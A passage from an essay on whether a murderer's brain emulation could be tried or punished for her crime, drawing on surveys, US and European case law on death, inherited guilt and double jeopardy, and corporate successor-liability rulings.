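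The results are harder to reconcile with an earlier finding by Kevin Tobia, discussed in Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”*. Tobia found that people are more likely to think someone is still the same person after a change for the better than after a change for the worse. If punishment followed those judgements, people would punish a reformed offender more than one who had become worse. Mott thinks such a result would be shocking and suggests several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is that people may not treat identity and connectedness as the same thing.

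In a later handbook chapter, *The Experimental Jurisprudence of Persistence through Time* (2025), Mott argues that ordinary people have several ideas of what it means for something to persist, and that the law probably does too, so far as it reflects their judgements. So it is risky to infer a verdict on Dana's emulation from whether people would call it "the same person".

The introduction to the symposium also warns that people may be too willing to let the state alter offenders in the name of rehabilitation if improvements seem to leave a person's identity intact. That risk would be greater with an emulation, because an operator might be able to edit its character directly.

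### What could a survey settle?

No known study from 2025 or 2026 asks people about blaming or punishing an upload, a duplicate or a digital copy. ISSEP's *Self-Connectedness and Punishment over Time* (2025) describes a grant to Mott for two studies, with 1,000 participants in total, on how perceived connection affects the length of punishment. The planned studies concern ordinary offenders, and the description gives no results.

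The closest evidence about software concerns artificial intelligence. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 3,559 people across two studies. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't attribute mental states to them or believe that punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution. The public might therefore be angry at Dana's emulation even though it is software. But if people want to punish even things they think have no mind, their wish to punish the emulation would be weak evidence that it deserves punishment.

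*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compares how people blame humans, machines and companies. It accepts that these judgements can't settle who is properly to blame, but argues that designers need to know how people will react to artificial agents. Legislators would have a similar reason to study reactions to emulations. An acquittal might damage trust in the courts if the public thought Dana had escaped punishment by being scanned. Jurors who thought the emulation was a new person might refuse to convict it whatever the law said. The brain-swap results suggest that any rule would face substantial opposition.

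Surveys are less useful for deciding whether a rule would be just. People's judgements are better evidence when they are confident, well informed and in broad agreement, and participants in these studies often disagreed. A survey can still undermine an argument that relies on what everybody would say, as the prison figures undermine the brain-transplant objection, but it can't show that the majority is right. Even if most people wanted the man with Adam's memories to serve part of John's sentence, he could reasonably ask what he had done to deserve it.

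## Could a court try an emulation under present law?

Before a jury could judge Dana's emulation, a prosecutor would have to put it on trial under criminal law that no legislature wrote with emulations in mind. The rules described here are existing law, but how they would apply to an emulation is a prediction. Most of the rules are American, but two come from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have respected the European Convention on Human Rights.

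### Is the emulation a person?

Criminal statutes apply to persons, and "person" is a technical term in law. *Legal Personhood for Digital Minds*, a series of posts on American law, opens with the jurist John Chipman Gray's definition of a person as "a subject of legal rights and duties". Every human being is a natural person. A company is a legal person because a legal system treats it as one, and a river in New Zealand has the same status. No government has given emulations this status, so the prosecutor would have to show that Dana's emulation is a natural person.

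Diamantis (2019) notes in *Limiting Identity in Criminal Law* that the American federal definition of "person" covers "individuals" without explaining what an individual is. Criminal law has roughly assumed a biological answer. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, defines a human being as "a person who has been born and is alive". One state defined a living human being as a living member of the species Homo sapiens, and in 2008 a federal appeals court accepted that definition as clear. An emulation would not meet either definition, because it has not been born and belongs to no species.

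But the Model Penal Code's definition specifies who can be the victim of a homicide, and the state's came from a law about what doctors must tell abortion patients, so neither was meant for defendants. The federal definition only lists what "person" includes, so a judge could in principle add to the list.

The prosecutor's best argument is that Dana was certainly a natural person when she fired the gun. If the emulation is Dana, then a person committed the murder, and a judge who dismissed the case would have to hold that she stopped being a person when she changed what she was made of. But a judge who didn't want to decide whether the emulation is Dana could reasonably leave that metaphysical question to the legislature. If the legislature then made emulations persons, the emulation could object that the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The prosecutor would answer that murder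 was already a crime when Dana committed it.

If the emulation's lawyer wins by arguing that it is not a person, the emulation might be worse off than if it stood trial for murder. Something that is not a person has no right to a lawyer, a hearing or its liberty. The police could seize the computer as evidence, and its owner might be free to delete the file.

### Has the accused died?

If the judge accepted that an emulation could be a defendant, the defence in case A would present Dana's death certificate. American states generally treat people as dead once their breathing and circulation, or all the functions of the entire brain, have irreversibly stopped. It would be hard to deny that a brain has irreversibly stopped functioning once a technician has cut it into thin slices. Diamantis writes elsewhere that, in law, whether someone is still around depends on whether "that body is still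 breathing".

When an accused person dies before trial, the case ends, which lawyers call abatement. American courts disagree about what to do when a defendant dies after a conviction but before the appeal. Some cancel the conviction and dismiss the indictment, under a doctrine called abatement ab initio ("from the beginning").

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected that doctrine in *Commonwealth v. Hernandez* (2019). Aaron Hernandez, a former football star, died in prison while his appeal was pending, about two years after a jury convicted him of first-degree murder. The trial judge thought precedent required her to vacate the conviction. Prosecutors asked the higher court to abandon the doctrine, or at least make an exception for defendants who kill themselves to erase a conviction for their family's benefit.

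Massachusetts has abandoned its earlier rule for defendants who die during an appeal, whatever the cause of death. A court there now dismisses the appeal and records that the conviction removed the presumption of innocence but that no appeal court affirmed or reversed it. The Massachusetts Appeals Court treated this rule as settled in *Commonwealth vs. Dwayne Griffith* (2024).

The judges found little support for the old doctrine. Hardly any evidence of it predates the late nineteenth century, and Massachusetts adopted it in 1975 mainly because other courts had. Its defenders argue that the state should not label people guilty before they have had their chance to appeal, and that it should not punish the dead. The court replied to the first argument that a conviction ends the presumption of innocence even while an appeal is pending, so erasing the conviction treats an undecided appeal as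 a successful one. The court acknowledged that leaving the conviction in place has the opposite fault of treating the appeal as worthless.

By the court's count, eighteen states and the District of Columbia still erase the conviction. So do all the federal appeals courts except one, which has not addressed the question. Most other states either leave the conviction wholly or partly intact or let the appeal continue, sometimes with a representative of the estate replacing the defendant.

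These differences would matter if Dana uploaded herself after her conviction. If the scan killed her during her appeal, a federal court would erase the conviction. Massachusetts would keep it on the record, with nobody to serve the sentence. The emulation might want to continue the appeal and clear Dana's name, but if it did so as Dana, it would risk having to serve her twenty-year sentence, since Dana would then be alive. In a state that allows a substitute, it could more safely ask to appear as her representative.

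In case A, no court tried Dana before the scan, so there is no conviction to argue about. Courts on both sides of this disagreement would close the case against her.

### A verdict on a dead woman

The prosecutor might ask for a verdict on Dana herself and decide later what to do about the emulation. Trials of the dead are rare. In the best-known recent one, Russia convicted Sergei Magnitsky in 2013, and the European Court of Human Rights later held that the trial had violated his right to a fair trial.

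Sergei Magnitskiy, a Russian tax adviser, alleged that officials had helped to defraud the Russian government of $230 million. According to Human Rights Watch's *Why You Should Read European Court Ruling Magnitsky* (2019), the authorities arrested him in November 2008, and he died in pre-trial detention a year later, without treatment for serious medical problems. A Russian court then convicted him of tax fraud. In *Magnitskiy and Others v. Russia* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights held that the posthumous conviction had violated the right to a fair trial. The International Enforcement Law Reporter's *European Court of Human Rights Finds Russia's Multiple Violations in Magnitsky Case* reports that the decision was unanimous and that the court also found a breach of the presumption of innocence.

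ECHRCaseLaw's *Conviction of a deceased (!) violates the fair trial* explains that a criminal trial requires the defendant to take part, which a dead person can't do, and that criminal responsibility ends with death.

An emulation would partly meet the objection about taking part, because it could instruct a lawyer, challenge witnesses and, if the scan captured that memory, describe the evening of the murder. But its taking part would not restore Dana's responsibility if she is dead. If the emulation took part as the accused, the trial would no longer be posthumous, and the judge would again have to decide whether the accused was the murderer.

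### Can guilt pass to an heir?

If the court finds that Dana is dead and the emulation is a new person, the prosecutor would need a rule that transfers a dead person's guilt to a living one. In Europe, the ruling in a dispute over a builder's taxes is an obstacle to such a rule.

The European Court of Human Rights set out the facts in *Case of A.P., M.P. and T.P. v. Switzerland* (1997). A Swiss man, Mr P., owned a construction company and died in February 1984. In October 1985, tax inspectors discovered that for several years he had taken money due to the company without declaring it as income. Swiss federal law made heirs liable for both the unpaid tax and the fine, up to their share of the estate, even if they had done nothing wrong. The tax office fined his widow and sons 3,875.85 Swiss francs for one tax period and 2,882.90 for the next. It had reduced the fines to a quarter because the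 family had helped work out what he owed.

The Swiss government argued that the family could have escaped by renouncing the inheritance. But the three-month deadline for doing so had passed more than a year before anyone discovered the fraud.

The European judges saw nothing wrong with collecting the unpaid tax from the estate, like any other debt, but the fines were meant to punish and deter. The court found by seven votes to two that the fines violated the presumption of innocence, and called it a fundamental rule that "criminal liability does not survive the person who has committed the criminal act". The two dissenters thought the fines were a tax measure and not a criminal penalty. Nobody could argue that about a twenty-year prison sentence, and neither the dissenters nor the Swiss government claimed that an heir can inherit guilt.

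American law reaches much the same result. A court may punish only the offender, a rule that Diamantis calls the identity principle. It rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process and on old common-law ideas of justice. Diamantis points out that accomplices, conspirators and parents held responsible for their children's offences are not real exceptions, because they have done something wrong themselves, like Shoemaker's bank robbers.

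A prosecutor could try to distinguish the emulation from Mr P.'s family because it remembers the killing and has the grudge that motivated it, whereas his widow did not remember evading the tax. The European court had no reason to consider this difference, but the rule it announced makes no exception for heirs who resemble the dead. Philosophers like Pummer and Shoemaker offer reasons for holding an emulation responsible even if it is not identical to the offender. A court would probably need new legislation before it could act on those reasons, and in Europe that legislation might breach the Convention.

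None of this protects an emulation that really is Dana. If she survived the scan, the murderer has not died, so the prosecutor can accept the Swiss ruling in full and still bring the case.

The ruling on unpaid tax also implies that the victim's family could claim compensation from Dana's estate before anything passed to the emulation, if the law let it inherit at all.

### The prisoner who said he had died

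Benjamin Schreiber was serving life without parole in Iowa for first-degree murder. In March 2015, kidney stones gave him septic poisoning, and he fell unconscious in his cell. Hospital staff resuscitated him five times, which he said was against his wishes. Three years later he applied for release, arguing that he had completed his life sentence because he had briefly died, and that he had not been sentenced to life plus one day.

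The district judge rejected this because Schreiber had confirmed he was alive by filing the application. In *Benjamin E. Schreiber v. State of Iowa* (2019), the Iowa Court of Appeals agreed. Iowa's statute imprisons such offenders "for the rest of the defendant's life", which the judges took to mean his natural life, whatever happened to him during it. They did not believe the legislature had meant to free murderers whenever doctors revived them. They reasoned that Schreiber had to stay in prison if he was alive, and that his appeal was moot if he was dead, which they thought unlikely because he had signed the court papers.

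Leagle lists the case as a decision without published opinion, so it carries little weight as precedent. It is also an easy case, because Schreiber's body recovered and nobody doubted that the man asking for release was the man the jury had convicted.

If a court convicted Dana and she underwent a destructive scan in the fifth year of her sentence, her emulation would have a stronger claim to release than Schreiber had. The Iowa judges had to consider only two possibilities in his case because a dead prisoner normally leaves nobody behind to release. Here, Dana might be dead while somebody in custody was still asking to go free. If the emulation is not Dana, her sentence gives the state no authority to hold it. A signature on the court papers would show that someone had signed them, but not that Dana was alive. The words "natural life" would also help the emulation because they suggest a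 biological life, though the judges used them only to rule out an early end to the sentence.

The prosecutor could rely on the judges' view of what the legislature intended. If lawmakers didn't mean a medical emergency to end a murderer's sentence, they presumably didn't mean a brain scan to end it either. This argument is persuasive if the emulation is Dana, but an intention to keep Dana in prison can't justify imprisoning somebody else.

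### One murder, two defendants

In case B, Dana survives the scan, so the state can try her in the ordinary way. Suppose a jury convicts her and the prosecutor then charges the emulation with the same murder.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the state from putting a person in jeopardy twice for the same offence. American courts interpret this to bar a second trial after a conviction or an acquittal, and a second punishment for the same crime. The protection applies to each defendant separately, so if two people commit a murder together, convicting one does not prevent a trial of the other.

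The emulation's lawyer can therefore argue that the state may not try it. If the emulation is Dana, the state has already tried it for this murder, and if it is not Dana, it has killed nobody.

The prosecutor has two options, both difficult. One is to agree that the emulation is Dana and ask the court to imprison it under the existing sentence, without a second trial. The emulation's lawyer would reply that Dana is already in prison serving that sentence. No court has had to decide whether a twenty-year sentence can apply to one prisoner in two places at once.

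The other is to argue, as a follower of Lewis might, that two people shared Dana's body when she fired the gun. They would then be ordinary co-defendants, and trying one after the other would be unobjectionable. Successive trials would also be unobjectionable if the court based guilt on psychological continuity without requiring identity. But a judge would have to adopt a disputed philosophical theory to convict, and criminal courts usually give the defendant the benefit of serious doubt.

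In case C, the prosecutor could avoid a second trial by trying E1 and E2 together, but the same problem would arise at sentencing. Two offenders can each receive the full twenty years, but if E1 and E2 are one offender with two bodies, the second twenty years look like a second punishment for the same crime.

When an American court resentences someone for the same crime after a successful appeal, it must credit the time already served. By analogy, an emulation that the law regards as Dana could claim credit for all the time she spent in prison, even if it runs from a file made before she went there and remembers none of it.

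Prison sentences also run by the calendar, and judges have never needed a rule for prisoners who experience time faster or slower than normal. An emulation running at a tenth of normal speed would experience a twenty-year term as two years, and one running at ten times normal speed would experience it as two centuries.

### One person from birth to death

Courts have managed without a theory of personal identity because they can identify defendants by their bodies. At trial, a matching face, fingerprint or DNA profile is enough to show that the defendant is the person who was at the scene. Diamantis found no court decision that cited Derek Parfit, a philosopher known for his work on personal identity. He argues that American criminal law treats someone as the same person from birth to death. Every jurisdiction allows life sentences, and some states permanently take away a convicted person's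 civil rights.

Some rules depend on bodies even more directly. Congress and many states allow prosecutors to indict an unknown offender by DNA profile alone and add a name when the police find a match years later. If Dana had left blood at the scene, such an indictment would match her remains but not her emulation, which has no DNA.

Diamantis thinks this reliance on bodies is a mistake. Nobody prosecutes a dead offender's corpse, even though it is the same body. Some courts have also hesitated to convict defendants with dissociative identity disorder when a different personality was in control during the crime, although in one of the cases Diamantis cites, from Arkansas in 1980, the conviction stood. Diamantis's most relevant example is the television series *Altered Carbon*, in which people's minds are stored on disks that can be moved into new bodies. Viewers have no trouble following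 the characters from one body to the next.

Diamantis would have the law look at psychological connections, above all moral character, instead of bodies. Part of the evidence comes from a study of people whose relatives had degenerative brain diseases. They were more likely to say a patient was no longer the same person when moral traits such as honesty had changed than when memory had failed. Diamantis proposes that once someone's disposition to crime has faded enough, criminal law should treat them as a new person, immune from punishment for the old offence. On this view, Vernon Madison, the Alabama prisoner with dementia, should have been able to argue that he was innocent, as well as that executing him would be cruel.

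Under the proposal, a newly started emulation of Dana would be guilty in cases A, B and C, because its character comes directly from the killer's. The emulation in case D would not be guilty, despite its similar temper, because nothing in it comes from Dana as she was on the night of the murder.

This is a proposal for reform, not a description of how courts decide cases. Diamantis allows that, for now, having a different body may be enough to show a defendant's innocence, since minds do not yet leave their brains. The legal scholar Chad Flanders has argued that expecting criminal law to take account of changes in identity at all is unrealistic. Flanders is probably right for the near future, and judges who have never needed a theory of identity are likely to identify defendants by their bodies.

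Diamantis does claim that one existing rule, the time limit on starting a prosecution, already reflects changes in identity. Nearly every American jurisdiction sets such a limit for at least some crimes. The usual explanations are that old cases are unfair to defendants and of little use to society. Diamantis finds these inadequate and argues that time limits make sense only because the defendant may have become a different person. A weakness of this argument as an account of present law is that murder usually has no time limit, even though murderers change as much as burglars do. Diamantis could answer that the exemption is one of the law's mistakes.

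Because of that exemption, a time limit would probably not help Dana's emulation, though it could matter if Dana had committed a lesser crime. In the Swiss case, an appeals board cancelled one of the two tax assessments because the authorities had missed a five-year deadline.

Suppose Dana had committed a burglary with a five-year limitation period, and her emulation sat in storage for six years before anybody ran it. The emulation should benefit from the limit if it exists because witnesses forget and evidence disappears, but not if it exists because offenders change, since the emulation is exactly as it was on the day of the scan. A court applying the statute as written would probably count the calendar years, unless it decided that being stored as a file counted as fleeing from justice, which suspends the limitation period in many places.

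### The likeliest result in each case

| Case | Likeliest result today | How firm is the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| A: destructive scan, one emulation | The case against Dana ends with her death, and no court tries the emulation | Firm about Dana, moderately firm about the emulation |
| B: Dana survives beside an emulation | Dana stands trial alone | Very firm about Dana, fairly firm about the emulation |
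| C: destructive scan, two emulations | The case ends with Dana's death, and no court tries either emulation | Slightly firmer than in case A |
| D: scan before the murder | Dana stands trial, and the emulation has no murder charge to answer | Very firm |

The result is most secure in case D, where the prosecution would fail even if the court accepted that emulations are persons and that Dana survives as one. In case B, an undoubted murderer is already in custody, so the court has little reason to look for another. The result is slightly more secure in case C than in case A because a judge willing to call one emulation Dana would still have to explain how two defendants could both be her.

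Case A is the least certain. The rules on personhood and death both favour the emulation, but they were made when nobody could confess to a murder after dying. The Iowa judges refused to read a sentencing statute in a way that would free murderers because of a medical accident. A judge facing an emulation that remembers the killing, answers to Dana's name and boasts of having got away with it might look just as hard for a reading that allowed a trial.

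## Could an offender escape justice by being scanned?

If a court would close the case against Dana in case A and leave her emulation alone, a destructive scan would let her escape punishment for murder, but only if the emulation is Dana. If it is somebody else, she has died to avoid a twenty-year sentence. The state has to worry about the scan either way, because an offender who wrongly believes she would survive as the emulation can be just as tempted by it.

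### Before the charge, during the trial or after the verdict

If courts treat every emulation as a new person with no criminal past, the timing of the scan determines what Dana avoids.

A scan spares the offender the most if it happens before she is charged. The police never question her, no jury hears the evidence, and no court finds her guilty. The drawback for her is that she has to be scanned before she knows whether anyone will catch her.

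If a defendant dies by being scanned during her trial, the case ends without a conviction. By then the evidence is public, and most people may think she did it. She would also need to be out on bail or have someone's help, since a jail is unlikely to give her access to a scanner.

An offender who is scanned after her conviction is too late to prevent a verdict, although some American courts would erase the conviction if she died during her appeal. She does escape her sentence, or the rest of it. If she has served five years of a twenty-year sentence, she avoids the remaining fifteen.

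### Would crime soar?

In Walker's *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, the prosecutor at an imagined trial of Hitler's duplicate argues that the court should punish the duplicate to deter crime. If duplicates go free, the prosecutor argues, crime will increase, perhaps catastrophically.

The prediction depends on what offenders believe about their copies. Suppose that Dana, while planning the murder, thinks she has a 50% chance of being convicted and sentenced to twenty years. Her expected sentence is then ten years. If emulations are immune from punishment for their originals' crimes, and Dana is certain she would wake up as her emulation, her expected sentence falls to zero, because she can have herself scanned if the police get close.

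Someone who thinks the emulation would be a different person sees the same scan as suicide. Most people would rather spend twenty years in prison than die, so the immunity is useless to her and her expected sentence is still ten years. Threatening to punish the emulation deters her further only if she cares what happens to it.

Many people would be somewhere in between. Suppose Dana expects to live another forty years, in her body or on a computer, and counts each year in prison as a year lost. If she is 75% sure that she would survive the scan, she has a 25% chance of losing forty years, so she would lose ten years on average by being scanned. She expects to lose the same amount if she isn't scanned and risks prison, so she should be scanned only if she is more than 75% sure. If conviction were more likely, she would not need to be as sure.

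| When she is scanned | What she escapes | Her chance of conviction, as she sees it | How sure she must be of surviving the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any charge | Arrest, trial, verdict and sentence | 50% | More than 75% |
| During the trial | Verdict and sentence | 75% | More than 62.5% |
| After conviction, with no time served | Sentence | 100% | More than 50% |

A late escape is also more valuable than an early one to an offender who doubts she would survive the scan, because she takes the risk only if she is convicted. If Dana is 75% sure she would survive, an early scan gains her nothing. If she can wait for the verdict, she has a 50% chance of avoiding both conviction and the scan. Otherwise, she takes a gamble that loses her ten years on average. Her expected loss before the murder is therefore five years instead of ten. If the state could prevent only late scans, it would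 restore her expected loss to the full ten years. It would not restore any of the loss for an offender who was certain of surviving, because she would get scanned sooner.

These figures leave out several factors. A year in prison is not as bad as a year of being dead, and an emulation might run for much longer than forty years. The emulation might also have no legal rights under present law, which would be a serious drawback to avoiding prison this way.

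Still, the example shows that punishing emulations would deter people who expect to survive as their emulations, the same people whom immunity would tempt. Nobody knows how many there are. Most people in Walker's informal survey would not be destroyed and rebuilt on Mars just to save travel time, but avoiding twenty years in prison is a better reason than avoiding a long journey. The number of such people would presumably grow if uploading became routine, since that would require many people to trust it. So immunity could plausibly cause a large rise in crime in a society full of emulations, but this is much less plausible when the first one is switched on.

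Punishing emulations for their originals' crimes might also deter people whom the threat of prison would otherwise not deter. A would-be murderer with six months to live has little to fear from a twenty-year sentence. But if he plans to be scanned and expects to wake up as the emulation, he has reason to fear all twenty years.

None of this shows that punishing the emulation would be just. Utilitarian theories justify punishment by the good it does, and critics object that the same reasoning can justify punishing the innocent. It weighs the harm done by the punishment against the harm done by the crimes it prevents, regardless of whether the prisoner committed the crime. If Dana loved her sister more than her own freedom, a threat to imprison the sister would deter her too. For an offender who regards the emulation as someone else, a threat to punish it works the same way, by endangering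 another person the offender cares about.

A supporter of deterrence can add that the state may deter crime only by punishing the guilty. This restriction is sensible, but it means the prosecutor must prove that the emulation is guilty before she can appeal to deterrence. Walker relies on the theory of persons as types for that proof.

### Companies that disappeared

Companies can already do something similar by dissolving or merging into another company after breaking the law, and courts have had to decide whether the penalty carries over. The rules that hold a company responsible for the acts of a company it has replaced or absorbed are called successor liability. They apply to emulations only by analogy.

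In Germany, companies have escaped fines by being dissolved. In July 2014 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, fined 21 meat producers and 33 individuals a total of €338 million for fixing prices. Two companies in the Zur Mühlen group owed €128 million of this. According to Mondaq's *German Federal Cartel Office Bundeskartellamt fines in the amount of €128 million*, after an appeal against the fines, the group moved major assets out of the two companies and liquidated them, and in October 2016 the authority had to drop the case against them. The Bundeskartellamt (2017) later put the fines it could not collect from the whole cartel at about €238 million. By then, an amendment had closed the loophole for new cases by making parent companies liable as well.

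This is better evidence for Walker's prosecutor than any thought experiment, because real defendants used a gap in the law once the penalty was large enough. But it shows only that companies avoided a penalty after the offence, not that they committed more offences because they could avoid one. Nobody in the Zur Mühlen group had to wonder whether they would survive the reorganisation, as an offender considering a scan might.

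American courts at first treated a dissolved company like a dead person. In *United States v. Safeway Stores* (1944), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit wrote that such a company "is as if it did not exist". The companies in that case had dissolved before the indictment, and the prosecution failed.

Three subsidiaries of Schenley Industries tried the same defence at a later stage. Soon after a grand jury indicted them for restraining trade and trying to monopolise it, they dissolved and became divisions of a new company with the same ultimate owner. They then argued that the case had ended with them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld their fines in *Melrose Distillers v. United States* (1959). It accepted that a federal prosecution ends when a human defendant dies or a company dissolves, unless a statute provides otherwise. But statutes in Maryland and Delaware, where the three were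 incorporated, kept dissolved companies in existence for pending proceedings. The Court added that a company can't go to jail and can meet its liabilities only with money, so it saw no more reason to excuse these companies from criminal fines than from civil damages.

In *United States v. BBF Liquidating Inc*, the U.S. Court of Appeals declined to follow the *Safeway* decision and reinstated an indictment against a California company that had dissolved before it was charged. Dissolving before being charged therefore protected such a company no more than dissolving afterwards.

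The leading European case began in February 2011, when Portuguese inspectors found that a supermarket company called Good and Cheap had broken the rules on working time and rest. A week later, the company registered a draft merger with Modelo Continente Hipermercados, which absorbed it on 31 March. The inspectors' reports reached Good and Cheap on 4 April, after it had ceased to exist, and the authority later fined Modelo Continente instead.

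In *Modelo Continente Hipermercados SA v Autoridade para as Condições de Trabalho* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that when Modelo Continente absorbed another company, Good and Cheap, it became liable for fines for offences Good and Cheap had committed before the merger. Otherwise the liability would have vanished with Good and Cheap, and companies could use mergers to escape the consequences of their offences. Everyone before the court agreed that a fine imposed before a merger is a debt like any other. They disagreed only about offences that the authorities had not yet punished. Modelo Continente also complained that its shareholders could not have known what they were buying, but the court replied that a buyer can inspect the other company's affairs beforehand and insist on warranties.

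### "Not truly another"

The rule against inherited guilt might seem to forbid all this, at least where the fine is a punishment. The European Court of Human Rights had applied that rule to Mr P.'s widow and sons in the Swiss tax case. It later considered the same question for companies, in a case that began when French officials accused a Carrefour subsidiary of extracting unfair advantages from 22 suppliers. In January 2009, about three weeks before the first judgment, the parent company dissolved the subsidiary into itself, saying it wanted to simplify the group. A French court eventually fined the parent €60,000.

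In *Carrefour France c. France* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the parent's complaint. It reasoned that the absorbed company is not truly "another" in relation to the company that absorbs it, because the assets, the shareholders and above all the business continue after such a merger. Punishing the surviving company therefore only appears to punish one person for another's offence. Carrefour had argued that this reasoning would also let a state fine a human offender's heirs. The court answered that convicting one human being for another's act directly violates the principle.

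Even after the ruling on Good and Cheap, France's highest criminal court still refused to let prosecutors pursue an absorbing company, because French law makes people criminally responsible only for their own acts. It reversed its position in a case about a fire that had destroyed Intradis's archive warehouses in January 2002. Iron Mountain absorbed Intradis in March 2017, and some of the victims summoned Iron Mountain to court.

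In *Chambre criminelle — 25 novembre 2020* (2020), the Cour de cassation rejected its old "anthropomorphic" approach, which treated a dissolved company like a dead human being, because a company can change its form without its business being wound up. In mergers covered by the European directive, a French court may now convict the absorbing company of the absorbed company's offence. The court may impose only a fine or a confiscation, and the absorbing company may use every defence that the absorbed company could have used. Because people must be able to foresee their criminal liability, the new rule covers only mergers agreed after the ruling, so it did not apply to Iron Mountain.

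Fraud is an exception. If the purpose of a merger was to help the absorbed company escape criminal liability, a court may punish the absorbing company even if the merger came before the ruling. The judges thought companies could have foreseen this. According to the Cour de cassation's *Notice explicative*, the absorbing company is then fully liable, whereas the ordinary rule limits its liability. The judges therefore approved an inquiry into why Iron Mountain had taken over Intradis, including whether it had carried out similar takeovers elsewhere in Europe. A pattern of such takeovers would probably indicate a business reason.

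A court could examine a scan in the same way. Dana's scan would look suspicious if she booked it an hour after a detective rang her, but not if she had booked it two years before the murder because of a tumour.

American law is stricter than the new French rule. According to Diamantis's *Successor Identity*, successors "always" inherit their predecessors' crimes. When a company splits, prosecutors can probably pursue either half or both, and a private contract can't assign the guilt to one of them. By one account, the auditor Arthur Andersen wanted to turn its Houston office into a separate firm so that prosecutors could prosecute that office alone, but the government refused. Dana might try something similar in case B by offering her emulation to serve the sentence.

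Diamantis thinks the automatic rule is unjust and often counterproductive. Suppose a large company with excellent safeguards buys a small one, unaware that an employee there has committed a crime, and puts its own safeguards in place. The buyer could not have prevented the crime and has already fixed the problem, so punishing it achieves little. Worse, the rule gives companies a reason not to investigate their past, since they could be punished for a crime they uncover even if they put things right. Diamantis would make a successor liable only if it inherited the organisational defect that caused or enabled the crime, such as a ruthless sales culture or weak checks.

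Like Diamantis's proposal for human offenders, this test would make Dana's emulation guilty because of its character. But if a technician removed the grudge while preparing the file, the emulation would go free on its first day, which gives an offender another way to escape justice. Diamantis admits that rewarding companies for reform weakens the threat that should deter them from crime. The state can still prosecute the employee who committed a company's crime, but if Dana is dead and her emulation is not guilty under this test, there is nobody left to prosecute.

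### How far does the comparison hold?

The comparison is strongest on continuity. The European judges asked whether the new company carried on the activity for which the old one had existed. Someone who bases personal identity on psychology would ask much the same about Dana, and the emulation continues more of her than Iron Mountain did of Intradis. The French judges also distinguished companies from people partly because companies can change form and carry on, but people could do this too if uploading preserves them.

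But courts adopted these rules for penalties that nobody has to undergo in person, because a company feels nothing and pays fines from its assets. The Supreme Court relied on this when it treated criminal fines like civil damages, and the French court stopped at fines and confiscation in ordinary mergers. If the emulation is conscious, it would have to live through the twenty years itself. A mistake about whether it is Dana would then be far worse than a mistake about which company should pay €60,000.

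Diamantis points out that shareholders and employees, most of them innocent, ultimately pay for what a company did when it is fined. This makes the rule more painful than it looks, but it doesn't help the prosecutor, because each shareholder loses only some money on an investment and none of them goes to prison for a stranger's crime.

The cases also differ in consent. Modelo Continente could have studied Good and Cheap's records and declined to merge, and Carrefour's parent company made the decision to merge. If the emulation is not Dana, it made no such choice and came into existence already liable. The fraud exception doesn't solve this, because any fraud was Dana's and the emulation took no part in arranging the scan.

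A legislature also has more control over companies than over people. Maryland could keep a dissolved company in existence for the purpose of paying its debts, because a company exists only as far as the law says it does. A statute could also say that Dana still exists for the purpose of serving her sentence, but if the scan killed her, enforcing it would only mean imprisoning somebody else.

The company cases therefore give fairly good support for taking money and property that Dana tried to pass to her emulation, but little for imprisoning the emulation unless a court has some other reason to think it is Dana.

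### Stopping the escape without convicting the emulation

Carrefour told the European judges that if companies were using mergers to avoid liability, the state should pass laws against this instead of sacrificing a basic principle. The judges were not persuaded for companies, but the argument is better suited to human beings. The state could pass laws that make it harder to escape justice through scanning, and no one would have to decide whether an emulation is guilty.

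The simplest remedy is to bar suspects from having themselves scanned. Courts could make this a condition of bail, as they already do with surrendering a passport. The ban would be easiest to enforce on prisoners, who can't get to a laboratory without the prison's help, and convicted prisoners have the most to gain from a scan. But it wouldn't stop a murderer whom nobody yet suspects, and it could be cruel to a dying defendant who is innocent and thinks a scan is her only chance of survival. A judge might allow her scan on condition that nobody runs the file without the court's permission, though the court would still have to decide later what to do with it.

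The state could also punish those who help. Many legal systems already make it a crime to help an offender avoid arrest, and a legislature could also make it a crime to scan someone known to be trying to escape prosecution. The technician survives the scan, is undoubtedly a person, and has done something wrong, so punishing them raises no question of identity. Under present law, a technician whose scan destroyed a living patient's brain might already face a homicide charge, since the patient dies and consent is not usually a defence. The new offence would matter most if the law came to permit destructive scans of living patients, or if technicians scanned only people who had already died.

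If the offence required knowledge, laboratories would have a reason not to ask questions, which is a weakness Diamantis also finds in corporate law. Requiring them to check each customer against a confidential list of suspects would address this, but would somewhat reduce privacy. It would not stop an offender who had her own scanner or could travel to a country that doesn't check.

Neither remedy works against an offender who already has a scan on file. Suppose Dana has a harmless scan in January, commits the murder in March and kills herself when the police arrive, leaving instructions for somebody to start the January file. The emulation is innocent of the murder, as in case D, so even a rule that punished every guilty copy would not apply to it. If Dana regarded the emulation as herself, she would think that she had lost two months of memories and avoided twenty years in prison. A court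 could forbid anyone to start a suspect's files while the case was open, but Dana's death would close the case, and the state would then need a reason to keep an innocent person switched off.

Danger can justify restraining a running emulation. States already detain some people whose mental illness makes them dangerous, without convicting them of anything. The restraint could be milder than a cell. The emulation could have friends, books and a pleasant virtual house, as long as it had no access to weapons, robots or other people's computers.

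But it would be a poor substitute for a sentence. If Dana hated only one man and he is dead, her emulation may be no danger, and the state would have to release it at once. If it is dangerous, the state might hold it for much longer than twenty years. And a comfortable virtual house would do little to deter an offender who expected prison.

A government might try to get round this by making the restraint long and unpleasant and calling it prevention. In Europe, that label would not decide whether the restraint legally counted as punishment. French law classed Carrefour's fine as civil, but the European Court of Human Rights applied the safeguards of a criminal trial because the fine was meant to punish and could have reached €2 million. Twenty years of harsh confinement for a murder would be hard to present as anything but punishment.

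A ban on evasive scanning would also have to be in force before the first offender was scanned. Germany closed its corporate loophole only for new cases, and France's ordinary rule applies only to later mergers, so some companies that had used the gap early kept the benefit.

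## What have writers on uploading proposed?

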